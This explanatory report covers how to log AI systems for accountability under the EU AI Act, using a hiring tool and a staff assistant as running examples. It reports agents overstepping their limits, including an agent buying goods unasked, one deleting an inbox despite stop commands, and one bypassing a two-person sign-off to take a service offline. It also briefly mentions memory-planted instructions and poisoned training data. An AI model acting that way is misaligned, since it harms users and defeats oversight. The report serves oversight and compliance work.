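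Two additions are not in the table. If the assistant has a memory that carries over between conversations, Pustozerova and colleagues would record what it reads from that memory and writes to it, because an attacker can plant an instruction there that takes effect in a later conversation. The vendor should also be able to trace a model version back to its training data. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, suggests giving each dataset and training run a unique identifier for this purpose.

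Solozobov's Decision Event Schema, a template for recording one decision, arranges much the same information in six groups: the context, the decision logic, the boundaries (such as thresholds and connected systems), quality indicators, any human override, and the timing. It has three levels of detail. A lightweight record contains only the required fields, a sampled record adds a short version of the logic and context, and a full record fills in all six groups.

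Even a full record can mislead, because it contains the data as the system received them. In one of Solozobov's fraud examples, a transaction that should score 0.85 scores 0.62 because the customer's history is out of date, and it passes without review. Its log is complete and looks like that of a legitimate transaction. The missing employment dates in the hiring tool would have the same effect. Somebody would still have to notice the fault, but the company could then use a full log to find the affected applicants, which it could not do with the log of triggered events.

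Links and permissions are easy to leave out. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether protected data left the company. If the assistant reads a confidential price list and emails a customer ten minutes later, a log that lists both actions and marks them as permitted can't show whether prices leaked. The log would also need to label the price list as confidential and the recipient as external, and record whether the email drew on the list. Janssen predicts that adding entries without such labels and links will help less and less. He has designed an experiment with three panels of experts to test this, but has not yet reported results.

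### Why replaying a language model may not reproduce its answer

If the hiring tool uses an ordinary scoring model with fixed weights, the vendor can probably reproduce a score by running the same CV through the same version, so storing the inputs may be enough. If the tool uses a language model, rerunning the same CV may not reproduce the original output, so storing only the inputs may not be enough.

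A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a raw score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, is a setting that controls how varied the output is. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which four tokens score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. At 0.5 the first token's share rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 45%. The software then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, where it affects every later choice. A replay with a 99% chance of matching the original at each token would reproduce a 100-token answer only about 37% of the time.

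The randomness comes from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. With the same seed, model, settings, text and numerical conditions, the answer will be identical. The numerical conditions are the hardest to reproduce, because a provider's servers process several customers' requests together in batches, and a different batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. This can happen even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites experiments in which repeated runs of one prompt differed despite zero temperature, fixed seeds and one request per batch.

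This obstacle may be temporary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition "a tractable engineering problem" and describes methods that make the arithmetic independent of the batch, with some loss of speed. Another method, from the LLM-42 project, checks the output and redoes it where necessary, so the extra work depends roughly on how many requests need exact repetition. A company could limit those requests to cases where the assistant is about to change a record. But a company that rents its model can't make the provider use these methods, and none of them can restore a model that the provider has retired or the earlier version of a web page that has changed.

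The organisation should therefore store the output itself. Replays are still useful for testing explanations. If the assistant copied a wrong address from an old email, an investigator could run the task 100 times with that email and 100 times without it, then compare how often the error occurs. To see how closely a single replay followed the original, she could find the first token that differs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) calls this position the divergence index.

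### Why agents are harder to reconstruct

A hiring score has one input, one model and one output. An agent may split a task into parts, hand some of them to other agents and combine the results, so no single log entry contains the decision. Solozobov calls this decision diffusion. The evidence is also scattered, because each component keeps its own log, and formats and retention periods differ. Responsibility becomes unclear when the agent that delegated the work has no access to how the others did it, and the others aren't given its purpose.

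He rates four kinds of system by how many of his six groups they can fill without extra logging:

| System | Groups filled |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5 of 6 |
| Machine learning combined with fixed rules | 3 of 6 |
| Machine learning with a human reviewer | 1 of 6 |
| Several cooperating agents | 0 of 6 |

The ratings are Solozobov's judgements, and he has not tested them on working systems. The zero applies to teams of agents built on large general-purpose models, so a staff assistant that works alone with a few fixed tools should do better. The third row is more surprising, because it describes the hiring tool. The tool's model can be versioned and rerun, but the reasons for a score, its reliability and the recruiter's reasons for departing from it all need additional records.

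For agents, Solozobov proposes that each component record the task it received, the limits on its authority, what it passed on and what it produced, with a shared identifier to join the records. This works only if every component cooperates. If the assistant sends part of a task to another company's agent, its own log will show the request and the reply but nothing in between. Pustozerova and colleagues also note that clocks on different machines may disagree, so log entries can be hard to put in order. Linking each entry to the one that caused it is safer than relying on timestamps alone.

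In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the traces left by OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. They gave it a series of tasks on a virtual computer, copied the disk after each one and compared the copies. The conversation files contained tool calls, their results and often some of the model's reasoning. But OpenClaw did not store the full text that it assembled for the model at each step, and it deleted its separate runtime logs after 24 hours. When asked to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks, so an investigator who looked only for scheduled jobs would miss some reminders.

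Gruber and Hilgert warn against treating the model's written reasoning as a faithful account of how it reached a decision. Some providers return only a summary of that reasoning, and it often omits information that influenced the answer. A record that the software checked a permission before an action is more reliable than the model's statement that it had permission.

### One task, step by step

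Suppose an employee asks the staff assistant to update a customer's delivery address from the customer's latest email and send a confirmation. A trace, a linked record of all the steps in one task, might contain nine entries:

| Entry | Follows from | Time | Operation | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 10:14:03.120 | Receive request | Employee account; prompt at reference P-5501 |
| 2 | 1 | 10:14:03.410 | Call model | Model version; instructions version 12; output: search for emails |
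| 3 | 2 | 10:14:05.002 | Search mailbox | Search terms; two emails at references M-118 and M-204 |
| 4 | 3 | 10:14:05.630 | Call model | Both emails as input; output: change address |
| 5 | 4 | 10:14:07.215 | Check permission | Role "sales editor"; rule 31; allowed |
| 6 | 5 | 10:14:07.240 | Change customer record | Old address; new address; success |
| 7 | 6 | 10:14:07.905 | Call model | Output: draft confirmation at reference O-8873 |
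| 8 | 7 | 10:14:31.400 | Employee approves email | Account; version of the draft approved |
| 9 | 8 | 10:14:31.780 | Send email | Recipient; draft O-8873; accepted by mail server |

If the parcel goes to the wrong place, an investigator can compare the address in entry 6 with the two emails in entry 3. The model may have taken the address from the older email, the customer may have mistyped it, or an attacker may have sent one of the emails. With entry 6 alone, the investigator would know which account changed the address and when, but not where the new address came from. Entry 8 records a human decision, which the third view covers in more detail.

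### What tracing tools record by default

Software teams already have tools for producing such traces. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardises how programs record their operations. A span is the record of one operation, and a trace joins several spans. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines names for the data in a call to a generative model. It requires the type of operation and the provider's name, and recommends fields such as the temperature, the number of tokens and the name of the model that responded.

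The prompt, the answer, the system instructions, and the arguments and results of tool calls are all "opt-in", meaning the software shouldn't record them unless someone turns that on. With the default settings, entry 6 would show that the assistant called the tool for changing customer records, but not the old address or the new one. A company that installs a tracing tool and keeps the defaults may believe it has a full record, then discover after an incident that it has mostly timings and token counts.

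OpenTelemetry's stated reasons for the default are the size and sensitivity of the content. Developers can leave the content out, put it in the trace, or store it separately and put a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry considers putting content in the trace best suited to settings such as testing. It recommends separate storage for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, since the company can then restrict access to the content separately. The specimen trace uses separate storage. For retrieved documents, the conventions call for at least an identifier and a relevance score. Because someone may later edit a document, the company also needs the version or a copy.

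The conventions are still marked as in development and do not yet include a common way to record references to separately stored content. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, a notice on the old page, says they have moved to their own repository. A company that adopts them now should note which version it uses, because field names may change.

### What an investigator can establish at each level of access

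The value of a log also depends on who can obtain it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, divide an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and set out what is possible in each phase at three levels of access. Applied to the staff assistant, the levels look like this:

| Access | Who would typically have it | Evidence | What it can support |
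|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The firm that trained the model | Model weights, training data and training records | A well-supported finding that training or a change to the model caused the behaviour |
| Grey-box | The company that uses the assistant | Prompts, instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and settings | The sequence of events and a probable cause |
| Black-box | A regulator or an affected customer at the outset | Inputs, outputs, timing and the reported version | That the behaviour occurred, but rarely why |

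In their invented case, a financial adviser's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour, with high confidence, to poisoned training examples. The advisory firm can show that a suspicious document in its retrieval store doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that its policy checks ran as configured. The regulator can show that the harmful advice was systematic but can't tell whether it came from the model or from its inputs. By the time the regulator investigates, the provider has updated the model.

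An authority that obtains the company's traces moves from black-box to grey-box access, but only if the traces exist. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear, from the processor's working memory to the training data. The full text sent to the model comes second and usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it. The training data last longest, but they normally stay with the developer, out of reach of the people harmed. The text sent to the model is therefore the most urgent thing for the company to capture, and OpenClaw failed to keep it.

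The company's logs cannot prove which model the provider ran, because they can only record the version name that the provider reports. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and retrieved data behind it. Providers have no standard way to supply such a link. The process model is also a proposal that its authors have not yet tested on a collection of real investigations.

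### What it costs to keep everything

The staff assistant receives 100,000 prompts a month, or about 4,500 per working day. If every prompt started an agent run, 5,000 runs a day would be a slightly generous estimate. With 200 steps per run and 20 kB per step:

- 5,000 runs × 200 steps = 1 million steps a day
- 1 million steps × 20 kB = 20 GB a day
- 20 GB × 180 days = 3.6 TB

That would fit on one ordinary hard disk, although backups and a searchable index would add to it. The estimate is rather high. The address change took nine entries, and 5,000 runs of that size would produce less than 1 GB a day. For the hiring tool, even a generous 1 MB per application comes to 12 GB a year, less than the assistant's estimate for a single day.

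A log can need far more storage if it saves the model's full input at every step, because an agent normally resends the whole conversation so far each time. If each step adds 20 kB, a 200-step run takes up 402 MB instead of 4 MB. At 5,000 runs a day, that is about 2 TB a day and 360 TB over 180 days, or less if runs reach the model's limit on input length. Storing each piece once and referring back to it avoids nearly all of this extra storage, and an investigator can still rebuild what the model received.

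Logging can also slow the assistant down if it has to wait for each entry to reach storage. The software can write entries in the background instead, but a crash may then destroy the last few, which are often the ones an investigator most wants. A sensible compromise is to wait only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email. A delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters there, but it would add up over hundreds of small searches.

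The most serious objection is that one large store of data is dangerous. A full trace contains copies of everything the assistant has read. If it summarises a salary file for the head of human resources, the salaries end up in the log, where an engineer who could never open the original file might see them. Someone who broke into the store would find material from across the company. The experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues raised similar concerns about incident reporting, where reports could leak data and the reporting systems could become targets. Separate access rights for content reduce the danger, but the company still holds the data, and the fourth view concerns whether it should.

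### Sampling, rolling buffers and tiered storage

One way to reduce the burden of full reconstruction is to keep full traces of some runs and short records of the rest. Choosing runs at random would bring back the problem of the applicant whom the sample missed. It is better to choose by consequence after each run has finished, when it is clear whether the assistant changed a record or sent something outside the company. If one run in ten did so, the full traces would take 2 GB a day. Short records of 0.5 kB per step for the other 4,500 runs would add 0.45 GB. Over 180 days that makes about 440 GB, roughly an eighth of the original total. However, the company would have only a short record of a run that caused harm without doing either, such as one that gave an employee wrong advice about parental leave, which the employee then followed.

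With a rolling buffer, the company keeps full traces for a week, about 140 GB, then deletes them unless an error, an alert or a complaint causes the system to save them. This works well for failures that people notice quickly, such as a deleted customer record, but badly for the hiring tool, because an applicant may not complain until months later. It can also miss a slow attack, in which someone gradually plants instructions in an agent's memory. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the Act's six-month minimum may run out before anyone recognises such an attack.

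With tiered storage, the company keeps everything but moves older traces to cheaper, slower storage. The last 30 days, or 600 GB, might stay searchable within seconds, while the other 3 TB could take hours to retrieve, which is soon enough to answer a complaint. This saves money without losing evidence, but the stored data is just as sensitive.

For the hiring tool, full records of every ranking cost so little that sampling would save almost nothing. For the assistant, it makes more sense to keep full traces of runs that change records or send messages, and to keep other runs in full for a week and then only as short records. The employee who got the wrong advice about parental leave would then have a week to report it before the exact answer was deleted.

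## The third view: record what people did with the output

The employee appears twice in the nine-entry trace of the address change. She makes the request, and she approves the confirmation about 23 seconds after the assistant starts drafting it. The trace doesn't show whether she compared the new address with the customer's email, or whether she realised that the assistant had already changed the record. Some researchers want logs to cover the person's part of the work too, because a person and an AI system can fail together while every component works as designed.

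### Failures that a log of system events misses

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, counting some incidents under several. The most common kind, with 261 incidents, was a system going beyond what the user thought they had asked for. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. A log of tool calls would list a successful purchase. A reader would also need to know that he had asked only for information to recognise it as a failure.

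In other incidents, people tried to step in or should have had the chance to. An OpenClaw agent kept deleting a Gmail inbox after repeated commands to stop. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must sign off production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Because the agent had the engineer's access, a log of permission checks could well have marked its actions as allowed.

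These counts cover only incidents that became public, so they can't show how common each failure is. The reports also seldom described what the user had to approve or how far the agent could act, so Wang and colleagues could distinguish only two broad levels of autonomy. Technical traces have a similar gap. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient, or who can retract the message.

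The deployer is responsible for filling part of this gap. According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies need their own evidence of what happened in their operations, but they often expect the vendor's documents to cover their processes.

### The six fields of an interaction trace

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a minimum set of six fields for recording how people and a system worked together. Applied to the two invented systems, they might look like this:

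| Field | Hiring tool | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | The recruiter goes on leave and a coordinator takes over the vacancy | An employee allows the assistant to send routine emails without asking |
| Declared and observed role | Declared: advice. Observed: nobody opens applications below rank 20 | Declared: drafting help. Observed: staff treat its answers as company policy |
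| Oversight checkpoints | The recruiter sees the score and the CV, then accepts or changes the rank | The employee sees a draft and approves it |
| Repair episodes | The recruiter reports a misread CV and the vendor scores it again | The employee points out a wrong address and the assistant restores the old one |
| Grounding signals | The recruiter confirms which qualifications the vacancy requires | The assistant names the customer and the new address, and the employee confirms both |
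| Final decision ownership | The person who rejected or invited the applicant | The employee who approved the email |

In the study of conversation, "grounding" means checking that both sides understand each other. AI engineers use it to mean tying an answer to a source. The table uses the first meaning because the paper lists grounding next to repair, another term from the study of conversation. An organisation that adopts the schema should write down which meaning it intends.

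The observed role is the hardest field to fill because a single entry isn't enough to determine it. Suppose the applicant ranked 31st of 240 complains. The vendor's instructions describe the ranking as advice, and her entry shows only a score and a rank. The company would have to look at the whole vacancy, or several vacancies, to discover that the recruiter never opens applications ranked below 20 and so is using the tool as a filter. It is therefore better to calculate this field monthly than to have the software fill it in for each entry.

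The decision ownership field, by contrast, is too easy to fill in. If the software enters the recruiter's name whenever a vacancy closes, the entry identifies an account but is little evidence of who made the decision.

The paper calls ordinary system logs "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people and AI do together, but this reading of the law is contestable. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reads Article 12 as limited to its three purposes at the level of the system. In that article, only the minimum list for remote biometric identification includes who checked a result. A vendor could reasonably argue that the deployer's monitoring, one of the three purposes, needs some record of overrides, but it would be hard to derive all six fields from the text.

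### The hiring case and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The workshop paper illustrates the schema with a synthetic hiring workflow and one real dispute. A synthetic case can show that the fields fit together, but not how often they would settle an actual complaint, because whoever invents the case also decides what went wrong in it.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy page ruled this out. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within a week and did not get the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

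Several of the six fields fit the case. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, which the tribunal took to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The repair came late, in February 2023, when an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update it.

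But the case supports the schema less than it first appears. Moffatt proved what the chatbot said with a screenshot, and an ordinary output log would have contained the same words. A record of what people did would have been more useful for the phone call Moffatt made to the airline on the day of the first booking to ask about the discount. The tribunal had no evidence of whether the employee mentioned the rule on late applications, and a note of the call might have changed the airline's position.

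### Reviewability: the whole process, from purchase to complaint

The idea of recording what people did with the output is older than AI agents. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) borrowed it from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. The court generally examines how a decision was made rather than whether it was right. It checks whether the official considered the relevant information, left out the irrelevant, and made the decision instead of handing it over entirely to someone else. A judge can answer these questions without understanding how a model works.

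Cobbe and colleagues divide an automated decision process into four stages, each with its own records:

- commissioning, which covers defining the problem, assessing the impact and buying the system;
- model building, from collecting and preparing data to training and testing;
- decision-making, which includes deployment, use and the consequences of each decision;
- investigation, meaning audits and the disclosure of records to outsiders.

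Much of this is paperwork that no logging component could write, but the paperwork can explain what is in the log. If an investigator finds very short reviews, and the company promised in its business case for the hiring tool to halve the recruitment team, that promise is a likely reason for them.

Cobbe and colleagues insist that records of a system's use capture "what actually occurs", because daily practice tends to depart from written procedure. Companies can easily miss this. In a company workshop described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), staff planned a logging platform to meet Article 12, while the planned actions for human oversight included documentation with screenshots and workflow diagrams. A diagram can show where the recruiter is supposed to check the ranking, but it isn't evidence that she did.

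For reviewability, Cobbe and colleagues want records that are accurate, proportionate, understandable and relevant to the people who will ask questions. This doesn't require recording everything, and they warn that a huge, unsorted store can hide the important facts as effectively as keeping no records.

### Article 14 and the chance to intervene

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight and applies to hiring tools from the same postponed date as the logging duty. A high-risk system must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions). They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

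*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance, treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate abilities, each of which must be available in time. The recruiter disregards the ranking when she draws up a shortlist without it, and she overrides it when she moves an applicant from rank 31 onto the list. Reversing is harder. If the applicant database sends rejections the moment a vacancy closes, she can no longer take one back without the applicant noticing. A one-day delay would give her time, and the log could show the delay by recording separately when she made the decision and when the rejection was sent.

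Janssen argues that a record can satisfy the logging duty without showing that oversight was possible. One of his yes-or-no questions is whether a human was able to intervene, which depends on whether someone had the authority and enough time to do so when the decision was made. A list of actions alone doesn't show either. He would also record who had that authority and how long they had between when they could see what was about to happen and when it took effect.

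In the specimen trace, the assistant passed its permission check at 10:14:07.215 and changed the customer record 25 milliseconds later, so nobody could have stopped the change. The email, however, waited for approval, so the employee had a chance to stop it, but the trace doesn't record when the draft appeared on her screen or whether she had a way to reject it.

Janssen claims only that such details are necessary. A company can fill in the authority field dishonestly, and an overseer with full authority and ten minutes to spare may still choose badly. He also doesn't claim that the Act requires this kind of record. His argument is strongest as advice to deployers to find out beforehand which facts would prove their oversight, in case they have to defend it.

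A signature doesn't show what people did with the output either. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record for work done by coding agents. The record must name an accountable owner, but listing human reviewers is optional. Reviewers are identified by a login or email address, and there is no standard field for what they examined. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't make the claims in the record true.

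### What override rates and review times can show

Suppose the log shows that the recruiter accepts 99% of the tool's 12,000 rankings a year and takes a median of eight seconds over each. She changes about 120 of them. At eight seconds per application, the whole year's applications would take her less than 27 hours.

These figures are a reason to check the oversight, but they do not prove that it failed. The tool may be accurate, and eight seconds is enough to see that an applicant lacks a compulsory licence. The recruiter may also read the CVs in another program and open the ranking only to confirm it. A long review time does not prove much either, since a page can stay open while she is at lunch. A high override rate could mean careful review, a bad tool or a recruiter who follows her own prejudices.

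The override rate is more informative when the company has an independent estimate of the tool's error rate. Suppose a second recruiter checks a random sample without seeing the scores and finds that 5% of the rankings are clearly wrong. That would be about 600 a year, so even if all 120 of the first recruiter's changes were correct, she would have missed at least 480. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends this comparison, and adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". That claim is too strong for small batches. If a tool makes one error in 1,000 cases, a batch of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no error to correct.

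*Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes two further measures that help show whether a reviewer who agrees with the machine is paying attention. The reviewer can record her own judgement before she sees the machine's, or the company can plant known errors and count how many she catches. For the hiring tool, the random sample of 240 applications a year would be enough for the first measure. If the recruiter disagrees with the tool on 10% of them when the score is hidden, but changes only 1% when it is visible, then probably either the score is influencing her or she has stopped looking at the applications. The company must keep planted CVs out of real decisions, so that a fictitious applicant doesn't take a real applicant's interview.

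The design of the screen also affects how often the recruiter agrees with the tool. If it asks for a reason only when she disagrees, agreeing is less work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a reason in both cases and auditing a sample of agreements. A recruiter who had to write a reason for each of 12,000 applications would soon give perfunctory answers, so the company might ask for a reason for one in every twenty agreements, chosen at random.

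### What studies have measured

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how users responded to Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask permission before it runs a command. Users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented for approval. The same kind of user can therefore look careless or critical depending on whether they are reviewing a command or a plan.

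The 97% alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one permission request in each with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The testers also may have had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own code. The decline within sessions is still a good reason to log how many cases a reviewer has already handled that day.

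People may approve fewer of an agent's actions without supervising it less. In an earlier study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the difference as small. A log that counted approvals but not interruptions would not have shown this change in how people supervise.

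Records of checking can mislead too, because a log can show plenty of activity even when the checks are ineffective. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that were unlikely to reveal them.

People can trust a system and still check its output. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, showed 56 participants, most of them computer science students, an AI system's answers to questions about seven videos. After each answer, participants said how they would handle a similar task. They chose to use the AI and verify its output in 230 of 392 cases, and to delegate fully in 48. At the highest level of trust, they chose verification 37 times and full delegation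 27 times. These are stated intentions, and people may check less in practice than they expect to. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording what users actually hand over, how they check it and when they take back control, but they have not yet tried the method.

### How record-keeping changes the work

All these measures assume that people behave the same way when the software records them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Cobbe and Singh, two of the three researchers behind reviewability, also worked on this study, so the objection comes partly from people who favour keeping records.

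The term builds on the work of Philip Agre, who in 1993 used "capture" for the way organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Chappidi and colleagues illustrate this with office attendance. When employers counted how often staff badged in, some employees stayed only long enough to badge, a habit known as "coffee badging". Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours. Recruiters could similarly get around a minimum review time by leaving a page open for 30 seconds. They could also meet a target for overrides by swapping ranks 31 and 32.

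For evidence, Chappidi and colleagues recruited 400 professionals with software development experience through the online platform Prolific. They screened them for experience of working with or managing algorithmic systems until they had 100 complete responses, from 21 countries. The main findings on behaviour were:

| Finding | Respondents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Record-keeping had changed their organisation | 58 |
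| The changes were positive | 50 |
| Employees had changed their behaviour | 22 |
| Employees had resisted or tried to evade record-keeping | 23 |
| The organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| The organisation had to record information it would prefer not to | 16 |

Some respondents described more careful work. Others wrote about colleagues who became "depressed or less focused", and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". The clearest example of a record written for self-protection came from a respondent who had seen people change information in bulk to meet performance targets, then change it back after the audit. A recruiter could do something similar with less effort by typing "relevant experience" as the reason for every decision.

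The survey's 23 reports of resistance show that it happens, but not how much it distorts a typical log. Respondents reported on their own organisations, most had five years' experience or less, and the questions covered algorithmic systems of every kind, not only logs of human review. Chappidi and colleagues also list subtler methods, such as delaying entries or interpreting events favourably, but do not measure how common they are.

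Supporters of the third view can point out that more than twice as many respondents reported positive changes as reported resistance. Recording is also partly intended to change behaviour. A recruiter who reads CVs more carefully because someone may ask about them is doing what Article 14 is meant to encourage. The fear of surveillance is a stronger objection. To address it, Chappidi and colleagues suggest consulting the people affected, limiting the use of records for monitoring workers, and checking regularly that the categories still describe the work.

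For the hiring tool, the company could use override figures to assess the tool and the workload, but keep them out of the recruiter's appraisal. It could tell her that it plants test cases without telling her which ones they are. It could also report review times only for the whole team, though with a single recruiter, the team's figures are hers. Data protection law, discussed under the fourth view, covers her records as well as the applicants'.

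## The fourth view: record as little personal data as possible

A log that shows how long the recruiter spent on each application also reveals her working pace, her breaks and how often she disagreed with the tool, alongside details of 12,000 applicants a year. Data protection authorities, privacy advocates and workers' representatives therefore treat the log itself as a possible source of harm. They accept that an organisation needs some record of what its AI system did, but they want each piece of personal data in it to have a stated use and a deletion date.

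### What can happen to a log

A log can leak. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text.

A company may also find new uses for data it already has. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies in the EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) reports that several of them had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, but have now promised not to. The statement is about training, but its warning that people who write to someone with a connected agent probably don't know the agent exists also applies to logs. The customer who emailed her new delivery address to the company had no reason to expect a copy of her email in the staff assistant's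 log.

Removing the employee's name from the log doesn't protect a customer named in the prompt. A prompt such as "write to Ms Novak about her missed payments" still contains Ms Novak's personal data. Talus (2026), chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's national regulators, raised a similar problem with search records that Google's parent company must share with competitors. Anonymising the person who searched doesn't remove the personal data of other people who appear in the records.

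Employees also have reason to worry about logs, since they might ask the assistant how to word a request for sick leave or a complaint about a manager. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him beforehand.

### The GDPR principles that apply to logs

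The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any log entry about an identifiable person. An account name or application number is usually enough to identify someone. Three principles in Article 5 matter most for logs:

- Purpose limitation: an organisation collects data for specified purposes and doesn't use it in ways incompatible with them. A company that records review times to check human oversight can't simply pass them to the recruiter's manager for her appraisal.
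- Data minimisation: the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. A ranking entry needs the score but not the applicant's home address.
- Storage limitation: the organisation keeps data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires.

The GDPR doesn't translate storage limitation into a number of months. The organisation chooses a period and must be able to justify it.

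Recent guidance from regulators deals more with training data than with logs, but some of it also applies to logs. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, recommends setting precise criteria and filters before collection, then further filtering, anonymisation or pseudonymisation afterwards. The same order makes sense for logs, because data that the software never writes can't leak and doesn't need deleting.

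### How the six-month minimum fits with the GDPR

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so it is unclear what would qualify as providing otherwise. On a wide reading, the storage limitation principle qualifies, and a company could delete a log entry after two months if it had no further use for it. On a narrow reading, the company would need a specific rule or a regulator's order to delete the entry that early. The narrow reading is safer to plan for, because a company that deleted early would have to defend its own judgement to the authority that asked for the log.

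The minimum also gives the company a limited legal basis for keeping the log, since the GDPR allows processing that a legal obligation requires. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), a platform can use the duty to protect minors in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to justify processing personal data only if it can demonstrate that the processing is necessary and proportionate. By the same reasoning, the AI Act could justify keeping six months of ranking entries, but not a copy of every CV in the log just because storage is cheap.

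The two laws therefore conflict less than they seem to. The provider chooses most of what a high-risk system logs, so it can do most of the data minimisation when it designs the log. Once the hiring tool automatically records a field, the company should expect to keep it for six months. The staff assistant has no such minimum while it stays outside the high-risk categories, so the company can delete an ordinary prompt after a week.

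Official guidance on the two laws together has been slow to arrive. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, announced that the EDPB and the European Commission would issue joint guidelines later that year. In June, IAPP reported that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. The GDPR may also change. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) lists a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that postponed the high-risk duties, as still going through the legislature in late October.

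In the meantime, a company can justify its log in the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for processing likely to pose a high risk to people. Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's information when they prepare one. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) uses GDPR practice as a reference for checking record-keeping under the AI Act, because organisations already have working GDPR procedures.

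### What employers must tell their staff

An employer that wants to use a high-risk system at work must first inform the employees who will be subject to it, along with any staff representatives (Article 26(7), European Commission text). For hiring tools, this duty and the logging duties start on 2 December 2027.

Employees who apply for an internal vacancy clearly count as affected. Whether the recruiter counts is less certain, because she uses the tool and it doesn't assess her. But if the company analyses her overrides and review times, she has a good argument that she is subject to it too. Outside applicants are not yet workers, so they get a separate notice under Article 26(11).

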